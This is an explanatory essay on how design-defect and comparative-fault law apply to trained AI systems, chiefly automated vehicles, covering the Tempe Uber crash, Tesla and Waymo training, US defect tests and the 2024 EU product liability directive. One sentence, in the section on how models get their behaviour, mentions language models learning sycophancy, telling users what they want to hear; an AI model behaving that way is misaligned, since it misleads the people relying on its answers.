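# Design-defect and comparative-fault law applied to trained AI systems

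## How accident law assigns responsibility, and what training changes

Tort law requires someone who wrongly injures another person, or damages their property, to pay for the harm. Two parts of it matter most when a machine causes the injury. Under product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, and in most big cases the plaintiff's main complaint is about the product's design. Under comparative fault, a court divides the cost among everyone who was to blame, including the victim.

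Judges and lawyers developed these rules for products whose behavior a person had specified, such as a ladder, a brake, or an airbag that fires above a set force. The rules fit trained AI systems less well, because a trained system's behavior comes from numbers that a computer has fitted to data, and there may be no engineer who wrote the rule that caused an accident. Courts and scholars have three main approaches to such cases. One is to keep the design-defect tests of product liability. Another is to judge the machine as if it were a driver, by whether it drove with reasonable care. The third is enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the accident costs of its activity whether or not it was at fault. Most of the argument so far concerns automated vehicles in the United States.

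### Negligence, and liability without it

American tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Its most common form is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, the plaintiff, ordinarily has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, as a motorist owes reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers. Second, the defendant breached that duty, for example by looking at a phone instead of the road. Third, the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law recognizes, which includes bodily injury and broken property but often not lost revenue alone. Fourth, the breach caused the damage.

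To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough to justify liability as a matter of policy. In practice, the second requirement usually limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. That limit will matter for AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not expect.

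A firm can also owe money for someone else's carelessness. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for the torts its employees commit in the course of their work. A taxi company is therefore liable for an employee's careless driving on the job, even if it hired and trained that driver well.

Under strict liability, a seller can be liable without having been careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, a product liability plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant sold the product and is in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts have given for strict liability is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured customer can. The plaintiff must still prove a defect, which is the main point of dispute.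 For example, a manufacturer owes nothing to someone who cuts themselves on a kitchen knife that has no defect.

When the victim was careless too, most American states apply comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the victim's damages shrink by the victim's own share. Each state's law determines whether one defendant may have to pay another's share.

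### Three ways for a product to be defective

The usual definitions come from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors that writes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter from an open law-school textbook, reproduces the two relevant versions. The 1965 version made a commercial seller liable for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition even if the seller had taken all possible care. The 1998 version divided defects into three kinds, a classification that courts have widely adopted.

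A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Typically the defect affects one unit or one batch. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Every unit has the defect because it is part of the design. The test for the third kind, a warning defect, is the same as for a design defect, except that "reasonable instructions or warnings" replaces the alternative design.

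A Texas case in the same chapter, *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, shows how much the category of defect can matter. Tiburicio Ledesma bought a new Ford pickup in March 1999. In June, when it had about 4,100 miles on it, he lost control and hit two parked cars. Both sides agreed that the rear axle assembly had come apart, but they disagreed about whether that caused the crash or resulted from it. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. The court reasoned that, without that instruction, the jurors might have held Ford liable for a design defect without finding that a safer alternative design existed, which Texas law requires in design-defect cases. The court added that a product's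 failure does not usually prove a defect by itself. The plaintiff has to identify the specific defect and rule out other causes.

An expert can compare a truck's bolt with its design drawing, but it is much less clear what a trained model should be compared with. Lawyers also disagree about which category of defect a learned failure belongs in.

States also disagree on what makes a design defective. Reed (2024), in *Predicting the Inevitable*, describes the two leading tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. The risk-utility test is based on the reasonable alternative design. Some courts mix the two. CALI notes that the 1998 Restatement was controversial partly because it seemed to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design, rather than merely allow them to offer one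 as evidence.

### How a trained model comes by its behavior

Engineers program a conventional machine with instructions such as "if an obstacle is closer than two meters, brake". When the machine brakes late, investigators can usually find the instruction and the person who wrote it.

Engineers who train a model set up a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. They choose an objective, which is a way to score the formula's outputs, and collect examples. They then run a procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve the score on those examples. The result is a file of numbers. The system's conduct in any situation depends on all of those numbers and on what its sensors pick up at that moment.

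In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021), roboticists Smart and Grimm and law professor Hartzog compare a modern image-recognition network with a household thermostat. The thermostat can be modeled with three parameters, and turning the dial a little produces a little more heat. The network has millions of parameters. If a model like that controlled the thermostat, nobody could predict the effect of a small turn of the dial without having seen that exact turn before. The paper also describes how developers fix mistakes. Suppose a detector for people in red shirts keeps labeling red apples as people. The system has no rule about apples for the developers to correct, so they show it many pictures of apples tagged "not human" until it stops making the mistake. The paper likens this to coaching. What the system learns holds only for inputs that are like the training pictures,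 "for a very complicated definition of 'like'".

Commercial driving systems work this way on a bigger scale. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo says it trains large "teacher" models to produce safe and lawful sequences of driving actions, then transfers their abilities to smaller "student" models that can run on a car's computer. Part of the training takes place in a simulator, where the driving model receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Tesla moved to training more abruptly. At a 2023 demonstration covered by InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that version 11 of the company's driving software contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code, and that version 12 had basically none of them and no line of code for identifying a roundabout. Chen, in *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, quotes a description of version 12 as a single network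 trained on millions of video clips.

During that demonstration, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without fully stopping. An engineer explained that only 0.5 percent of human drivers in Tesla's data came to a full stop. Musk said the company had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. This was a sales event and the figures are Tesla's own, but it is plausible that a model trained on human driving would learn rolling stops without anyone programming them, and that the company would correct this with more training.

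Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also get their behavior from training. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then adjust them toward answers that people or other models rate highly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists tendencies that such models inherit from training, including sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear instead of giving a better answer. The paper also notes that rewording a request can change a model's behavior.

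Learned behavior is not random. Software is deterministic, as Smart and colleagues say, meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs. An investigator with a good log can often replay an accident and watch the model make the same mistake again, but the replay will not show a line of code that explains the mistake.

Training also bears on liability because the developer installs the same parameters in every vehicle that runs a given release. If one taxi brakes late for a certain kind of pedestrian in a certain kind of light, the other taxis running that release are disposed to do so too, whereas one human driver's lapse doesn't dispose other drivers to repeat it.

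The other effect of training is that repairs are harder to contain. A programmer can often patch one instruction without affecting anything else, but retraining shifts many parameters at once, and those parameters also govern how the car behaves on bends, in rain and behind buses. A model retrained to brake sooner for doubtful shapes at dusk may also brake for shadows and plastic bags. Developers know this can happen, and it is a good reason to retest the whole system after each fix. Waymo describes a cycle in which an automated critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained model is tested in the simulator. The company puts the new version on the road only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

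### What people still choose by hand

People choose much of an AI product directly, including its sensors, rather than leaving it to training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends the company's decision to supplement cameras with radar, lidar (a laser rangefinder) and detailed maps, which some think a car can do without. It also describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. That layer is partly AI itself, so the boundary between what is chosen and what is learned is not entirely clear. But people still decided to include it, and the industry is divided on whether to do so. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says that competitors' growing reliance on single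 end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a plaintiff's lawyer could make the same criticism of a company that left the layer out, without having to explain how neural networks work.

People also set the operational design domain, the roads and conditions a driving system is designed for. They write the warnings, decide how closely to monitor the person supervising the system, and approve each release.

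On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The car was traveling at 45 mph when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It registered a coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. Uber left that braking to the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

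According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, engineers had also added a feature called "action suppression," which delayed planned braking for one second so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked what operators were doing, though it had the means to.

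The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The Board does not assign legal fault, so these are not findings of liability, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of damages suits. Still, a lawyer would find much in the report useful, including that people chose the one-second delay for a reason that a jury could weigh.

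### Who is driving

Responsibility also depends on what the human in the car was supposed to be doing. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for liability.

A Level 2 system is driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must take the wheel when prompted. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operational design domain and needs no human ready to take over, so anyone inside is a passenger. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the federal car-safety regulator, follows SAE's definitions and groups Levels 3 to 5 as "automated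 driving systems".

The level describes the role that the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a neglectful one. Likewise, under the NHTSA order, a system counts as automated driving whether or not a safety operator is on board, and prototypes count too. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the order, notes that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 crashes as automated-driving crashes, and vice versa.

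These definitions exist for engineering and crash statistics. They do not determine who pays for a crash, but they do suggest whom a victim will sue first. A Level 2 car has a human driver who owes the ordinary duty of care, while an empty Level 4 taxi has no such driver.

### The taxi and the pedestrian

A hypothetical case, simpler than Tempe, makes the legal approaches easier to compare. Developer D trains a driving model. Operator O runs it in Level 4 taxis, with a safety supervisor on board. Pedestrian P crosses against the light at dusk, and a taxi hits P. According to the log, the model detected P but braked about a second late. At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet in a second. P's damages are $1 million. D later retrains the model, and the new version would have stopped in time, but it brakes needlessly more often elsewhere, which can jolt passengers and cause rear-end collisions.

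This second of delay came from training, not from code that someone wrote, but the rest of the case is fairly ordinary. P was careless, so comparative fault will reduce the award. A jury can judge whether the supervisor was watching the road, as it would for any driver. If the supervisor is O's employee, O is liable for any lapse. O also chose where and when to run the taxis and how to keep supervisors alert. O sold rides, which are a service, and Gabison and Xian note that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence inquiry.

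D is the difficult defendant because P has to prove that somebody at D was careless, and it may be that nobody was. The careless act might be training on too few examples of pedestrians at dusk, skipping a test, or releasing the system too soon. Smart and colleagues argue that when builders are at fault for behavior they could not reasonably have anticipated, the fault lies in failing to test the system and to tell operators and users what the tests did not cover. That is a sensible place to look for fault, but it does not help P if D tested thoroughly and disclosed the gaps.

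Under strict product liability, P does not have to make that search but must prove a defect. The log shows only that the car braked late, and under a rule like the one in *Ledesma*, a failure alone does not prove a defect. P's best evidence is the retrained model, which would have stopped. D will respond that the retrained model brakes needlessly.

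## Which kind of defect a learned failure is

P would much rather prove a manufacturing defect than a design defect, because P would then need to show only a harmful departure from the intended design. In a design-defect claim, many American courts expect evidence of a safer alternative, and D can then argue about how much needless braking that alternative would have caused. So the two sides will dispute which kind of defect the failure is before they argue about D's engineering.

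### The car that runs a red light

*Top considerations for developing AI-powered ADAS*, an Automotive World article on driver-assistance systems by four lawyers at Haynes Boone, illustrates the dispute with an example. A carmaker trains a cruise-control feature on recordings of human drivers so that it will stop at traffic lights. Nearly all the drivers stopped at red, but a few did not, and from them the model learned to run the light in one set of circumstances. A customer's car later encounters those circumstances, runs a red light and causes a crash.

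The plaintiff argues that a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The maker intended this car to stop at red lights, and the car did not stop, so the plaintiff concludes that it had a manufacturing defect and that the maker is strictly liable.

The maker argues instead that the failure is a design defect, meaning a defect in the plan that every unit follows. Every car on this release has the same parameters, so each would have run that light. The maker also chose the training method, tested the resulting model and released it deliberately. The plaintiff would therefore have to prove a design case. Automotive World also gives a blunter defense, that the model did what it was built to do, which was to correlate camera images with what drivers did, and that the fault was in the data.

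The weak point in the plaintiff's argument is the premise about intention. No maker intends its product to hurt people, so if a car departed from its "intended design" whenever it did something its maker did not want, a badly placed fuel tank that caught fire would be a manufacturing defect too. Design defects would disappear as a category, which the American Law Institute cannot have meant when it gave them their own test. "Intended design" has to mean something like a drawing or a specification. The Texas court's phrase in *Ledesma*, "specifications or planned output", does not help the plaintiff, because "output" there means the trucks coming off the line.

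The maker's argument also fails in some cases, because a flaw that every unit shares is usually a design defect but can be a manufacturing defect if every unit departs from the intended design. If a supplier's steel is too soft and every truck gets a soft axle, every truck departs from the drawing. Similarly, if engineers plan to train on a cleaned set of recordings and somebody loads the uncleaned set by mistake, the whole fleet runs on parameters that the plan would not have produced. A manufacturing claim then looks right even though the cars are identical.

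A plaintiff can also look for a written requirement. A trained model has no blueprint of its behavior, so the closest substitute is the developer's list of what the model must do. "The car shall stop at every red light" is an ordinary engineering specification, and a release that runs a red light departs from it. But whether a failure counts as a departure depends on how the requirement is worded. If the engineers wrote "fewer than one missed light in ten million", a single missed light may be within the specification. Relying on written requirements would also reward developers for making them vague, which courts should not encourage.

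For an ordinary learned failure, where the developer trained the model as planned and released the version it meant to release, the design label fits better than the manufacturing label. Carnat reaches the same conclusion more directly in *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles*, reasoning that manufacturing defects usually concern hardware and come from poor quality control, so they seldom involve the driving software. That is mostly right, but it overlooks errors introduced while the software is being delivered from the developer to the car. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the federal judge dismissed the manufacturing claim before trial.

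### The taxi, the corrupted update and the car that keeps learning

All of O's taxis running that release would have braked late for P in that light, so P's case is a design case unless D's documents contain a requirement such as "begin braking within half a second of detecting a pedestrian" and the release failed to meet it. P's lawyer should ask for those documents early.

Suppose instead that D's release was fine, but the file became corrupted while one taxi was downloading it. An investigator can compare the checksums of the taxi's copy and D's master copy. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of a file changes. If the checksums differ, the taxi departed from its design as plainly as a truck with the wrong bolt, and nobody has to explain what the altered parameters do. To prove causation, the investigator can replay the log on the master copy and see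 whether it would have stopped the taxi in time.

P's difficulty in that case is timing, because American product liability law requires the defect to have existed at the time of sale, and O may have bought the taxi a year before the update. P would have to persuade a court that the update was a new delivery of a product. Failing that, P could make a design claim that the taxi should have refused to drive on a file that failed its checksum.

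A car that goes on learning after sale is harder to classify. Suppose each car adjusts its own parameters on the roads it drives. After six months, no two cars are alike and none matches the file it shipped with. A checksum would flag all of them, including the good ones, even though D intended them to change. The cars still share the learning procedure and any limits D put on it. If one car has learned to roll through stop signs on a quiet street, the plaintiff can bring a design claim, arguing that D should have locked the stopping behavior so that no car could unlearn it. A manufacturing claim is available only if the car went outside the limits D had set.

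The timing problem also arises here, because the system had not learned the faulty behavior when it was sold, although it was already capable of learning it. Waymo's practice of retraining centrally and testing each release avoids most of this problem and would make lawsuits much simpler.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Some plaintiffs do not have to prove which kind of defect caused their accident. Under section 3 of the 1998 Restatement, which lawyers call the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect without proof of what it was. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. A comment to the section gives the example of a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. The plaintiff in such a case should not have to pay to find out whether the fault was in the design or the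 manufacturing.

Courts differ on how readily they infer a defect from a malfunction. In *Cassisi v. Maytag* (1981), about a house fire that seemed to have started in a clothes dryer, a Florida appeals court held that a malfunction in normal operation supports an inference that the product was defective both when it failed and when it was new. The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ridgway* (2004), about a two-year-old pickup that caught fire on the road. It said section 3 generally covers only new or almost new products and ruled for Ford.

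The doctrine would fit well if a taxi drove at full speed into a parked fire engine on a clear morning, because competent drivers and working machines do not do that. But careful human drivers also hit people who step out against the light at dusk, as P did, so P probably cannot meet the condition that the accident be of a kind that ordinarily points to a defect. P's own carelessness would not rule out the inference of a defect, since only a *sole* outside cause does that.

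The doctrine also suits products that either work or are broken. A kettle that boils water a thousand times and then explodes has almost certainly cracked or shorted somewhere. A trained driving model can avoid a million pedestrians and then hit one, even though its parameters are intact and unchanged.

Suppose O's fleet meets ten million pedestrians at dusk in a year and brakes late for ten of them. A court could call those ten events malfunctions or the residual error of a system that works. The parties disagree about whether one in a million is too many, and neither label settles that. If every residual error counted as a malfunction, D would be liable for every failure and the requirement to prove a defect would have no effect.

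Plaintiffs have a fair answer where the failure is blatant. Section 3 requires that the product failed at its obvious job, but it does not require that anything broke. The aircraft with badly designed wings, for example, left the factory exactly as designed. A car that runs a red light in good visibility has failed at its obvious job, whatever its parameters look like. This argument does little for P, however.

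### What an ordinary consumer expects

The consumer-expectations test is another way to win without proving an alternative design, and Florida is a leading example of a state that has kept it. William Aubin supervised construction work in the early 1970s and breathed dust from joint compounds and ceiling sprays that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. He won at trial, but an appeals court reversed, applying the 1998 Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court rejected that requirement and kept the consumer-expectations test, which it had adopted from the 1965 Restatement. Plaintiffs in Florida do not have to prove an alternative design, although either side may offer evidence of one.

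Kansas and Oklahoma also judge designs by consumer expectations. Texas, Iowa and Wisconsin generally require proof of a safer alternative design, while California and Pennsylvania let plaintiffs proceed under either test. The same log could therefore be enough for P to win in Florida but not in Texas.

The test uses the expectations of the ordinary consumer, not the plaintiff's own. A comment to the 1965 Restatement describes that consumer as someone who buys the product and has the knowledge common to the community. P bought nothing, so the test, taken literally, would have the jury ask what taxi customers expect about a danger to somebody else. Courts let bystanders sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who can inspect the product and choose another. But that reasoning addresses who may sue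 and leaves open what a pedestrian should expect of a robotaxi.

Marketing matters because it shapes consumers' expectations. The Florida court in *Aubin* favored the consumer-expectations test partly because manufacturers create the product image that leads people to buy. Evidence about those expectations can conflict, as it did in *Benavides*. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), before George McGee bought his Model S, Tesla ran a commercial that described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". But the owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver.

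There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and the parties disputed whether he had read the manual. He testified that his beliefs came from information on the vehicle and probably from online videos. He understood that noticing stop signs was his job but, according to the plaintiffs, also believed that the car would stop for a parked car. If one owner can hold both beliefs, a jury will have some trouble deciding what the ordinary consumer believes. McGee's car hit a parked car, which then struck two pedestrians who had presumably never considered what Tesla's manual said.

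Critics say the public has no settled expectations of a system this new. The California Supreme Court made a similar point in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) about a car's wheel assembly, which is much less obscure than a neural network. The court reasoned that everyday experience does not tell a driver how the assembly should behave in a particular collision, so in such cases the jury should weigh risks and benefits instead.

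The expectations may also be wrong. Carnat argues that the test leads to unreasonably high expectations of automated vehicles, but it could equally lead to low ones. If people distrust robotaxis, the makers would owe them less safety, and a flaw that got enough publicity might stop being a defect because everyone had come to expect it.

The usual reply is that people can have expectations of a machine without understanding it. The court in *Soule* accepted that drivers may expect their cars not to explode while idling at a stoplight. Similarly, people don't need to understand neural networks to expect a driverless taxi to stop at a red light. Driverless cars are also becoming more familiar. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and in some cities people walk past them every day.

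These replies work for the blatant failures, but P's case is close. A careful human driver might not manage to stop for someone who crosses against the light at dusk. Some ordinary people would still expect a robotaxi to stop, because a computer doesn't get tired or look at its phone. Two juries could easily disagree, and the test would give an appeals court little basis for saying which was right.

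### The European directive

European law largely avoids the dispute about labels. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), due to apply from December 9, 2026, uses one test for every defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect", or if it falls short of a legal safety requirement. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but "entitled" means that the judge decides the level of safety, not public opinion, and "a person" includes bystanders such as pedestrians. German courts have long sorted defects into design and manufacturing defects, but under the directive the sorting does not change what a claimant has to prove.

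The definition of a product now includes software. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that whether software counted was disputed under the old directive of 1985. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity remains exempt from the rules.

The European Parliament and Council told courts to consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after a product goes on the market. The text doesn't specify whether this helps claimants or manufacturers. A claimant will say that people are entitled to expect a learning car not to learn dangerous habits, while a manufacturer could say that anyone who buys one should expect its behavior to vary. The claimant's reading is more consistent with the rules on control.

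Under those rules, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defense if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within its control. That control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This removes most of the timing problem that a plaintiff would face in the United States over the corrupted file or the learning car.

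P's best evidence, the retrained model, is of limited use in Europe because, under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update came out later. P would have a stronger case by showing that D already had the improved model and did not install it in the taxis, since a missing safety update can make D liable. D would again answer that the new version brakes needlessly.

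D could also try the development-risk defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Proving that nobody could foresee what a neural network would learn is not enough, because testing might still have revealed the defect. If a simulator run with pedestrians at dusk would have exposed the late braking, the defense should fail.

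The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, with help from several presumptions that the defendant may rebut:

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case.
- It does the same if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
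- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the American malfunction doctrine and has the same problem with rare errors. P would rely on the rule about excessive difficulties, which is slightly odd because P has to show that a defect is likely before a court will presume one. In a country such as Germany, where judges ordinarily want to be convinced of a fact, this makes the defect significantly easier to prove. Where a court asks only whether a fact is more likely than not, P seems to gain nothing on that point.

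The European Parliament and Council allowed courts to reduce a manufacturer's liability, even to nothing, because the victim was at fault, but not because a third party helped cause the damage. So if the safety supervisor was looking at a phone, D still owes P the full amount, less any reduction for P's own carelessness. If a court reduced the $1 million by 20 percent because P crossed against the light, D would owe $800,000 whatever the supervisor did, and would have to rely on national law to recover part of it from O.

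### How far member states have got

A directive binds governments, which must then write it into national law. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27, while Austria still had no government bill before its parliament on December 4. At least four of the 27 countries have now finished, with the deadline days away.

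In countries that are late in implementing the directive, a claimant cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. This may be enough to resolve some disputes about disclosure, but it will not create a presumption that is missing from the national statute.

Products that reached the market or entered service on or before December 8, 2026 stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the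 hazard. Replacing a car's whole driving model could qualify, but a routine fix probably would not.

The directive is meant to give the same protection everywhere, with a few permitted exceptions, but the national versions already differ. Finland's draft omits the development-risk defense, as the directive allows. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", and Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defense lawyers, doubt that the directive allows this. On disclosure, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that a Danish court could order a company to compile existing information into new documents, whereas a Finnish court could only regulate how the company presents evidence it already has. This difference could matter more than the wording of any presumption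 to someone trying to reconstruct how a model came to brake late from training records spread over many teams and systems.

Each country's own law still governs claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation. However, members of the European Parliament were split as of October over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

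## The risk-utility test and the search for a safer alternative

In most American states, P's design claim will fail unless P can show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a better one that D could have built. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, reviewed ten years of decisions and concluded that the overwhelming majority of states require plausible proof of such a design before a claim can reach a jury. They had drafted the 1998 Restatement, so they were assessing their own work, and Clune (2024) still counts the design standard among the most controversial issues in product liability. Even in states that don't require an alternative, P is much better off with a convincing one.

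### From a drifting barge to a braking model

The risk-utility test is section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, which asks whether leaving out a reasonable alternative design made the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson explain that they were putting into plain words a formula for negligence from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (p) times the loss it would cause (L):

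B < p × L

Suppose keeping an attendant on board costs $500 and removes a 1 percent chance of losing a $100,000 barge. The expected loss is $1,000, so the owner should spend the $500. In a design case, the precaution is the alternative design, and its burden includes the money it costs, any usefulness the product loses and any new dangers it creates.

The rule does not use the word "negligence". Many courts were attached to the phrase "strict liability", and Twerski and Henderson feared that those courts would reject a Restatement that openly gave it up. They did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". A court can therefore apply what is in substance a negligence test and still call it strict liability.

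P still does not have to find a careless person at D, but this advantage is modest. Most courts judge a design by what the maker could have known at the time of sale, which brings the claim close to ordinary negligence. A small minority judge it by the knowledge available at trial, but they also weigh risks against benefits.

According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the Restatement's comments do not require a prototype of the alternative design or a product on the market that uses it, as long as an expert testifies that the maker could reasonably have adopted it. The alternative must also be safer overall. *Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts, quotes a Restatement note that an alternative is not reasonable if it makes the product no safer, or more dangerous. The fact that it would have prevented one particular injury is "of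 no moment". A companion New Jersey Courts instruction adds that a design is not automatically defective because another would have been better on balance.

### What D could have done differently

Nobody can sketch a better set of parameters the way an engineer can sketch a better fuel tank, so a plaintiff has to describe the alternative as a change in how people train the model or build the rest of the car around it. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi predicted that the alternative would usually be a few changed lines of code at almost no cost, which would make the plaintiff's case very appealing. That prediction fits hand-written software, but to change a learned behavior, the developer has to retrain the model and then test all of it again.

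A braking system can err by braking too late for a real pedestrian or by braking for nothing. If D only makes the model more cautious, late stops will decrease but needless ones will increase. Better information, from more training examples or a better sensor, can reduce both. P's expert should look for an alternative that improves the information, because D will have far fewer objections to it.

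More training data is the obvious candidate. P would argue that D should have collected more recordings of people crossing at dusk. Showing that D could have obtained them should be fairly easy, since they could have come from its own fleet, staged crossings or a simulator. P must also show that a model trained on them would have braked about a second sooner and driven no worse elsewhere, which is much harder. The Restatement's comments don't require a prototype, because an engineer can calculate what a metal guard will do before anyone has made one. But nobody can calculate what a model will do after training on another 50,000 clips, and two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models if the examples arrive in a different order. In practice, P therefore needs a prototype, which means having someone train the model and test it.

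A changed objective is easier to find in the documents. When D trained the model, its engineers decided how heavily to penalize late braking compared with needless braking, and P's lawyer can question under oath whoever chose that weight. If D trained several versions with different weights and compared them, its files already contain the alternatives and their test results. But a heavier penalty for late braking may only replace late braking with needless braking. Uber's engineers made the same trade-off by hand with their one-second delay.

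An additional sensor is a more conventional alternative, and P can prove it was feasible by pointing to competitors that use one. In the Toyota sudden-acceleration litigation, which settled for $1.5 billion according to Marchant and Bazzi, plaintiffs argued that other makers had already installed systems that let the brake override the throttle. But a rival's use of a part doesn't prove that every product needs it. In *Branham v. Ford* (2010), South Carolina's highest court observed that a bicycle without a light or bell is not defective just because other bicycles have them. P also has a causation problem, because the log shows that the model did detect P. The expert would have to show that a sensor such as lidar would have raised the model's confidence enough for the car to brake sooner. Uber's car in Tempe had lidar and detected the pedestrian, but still hit her.

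A hand-written safety layer is probably the easiest alternative to test. P's expert can write a rule such as "brake if a solid object is moving into the car's path and is within stopping distance", run it on the log and see when it would have triggered. This requires no retraining, and the physics of the earlier stop is simple. D will reply by running the same rule over millions of recorded miles and counting the false alarms. In Tempe a plaintiff would hardly have needed this test, because Volvo's emergency braking was already in the car and Uber had switched it off. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's observable safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. That would make the presence of such a layer important evidence, though a court would still have to check that it worked.

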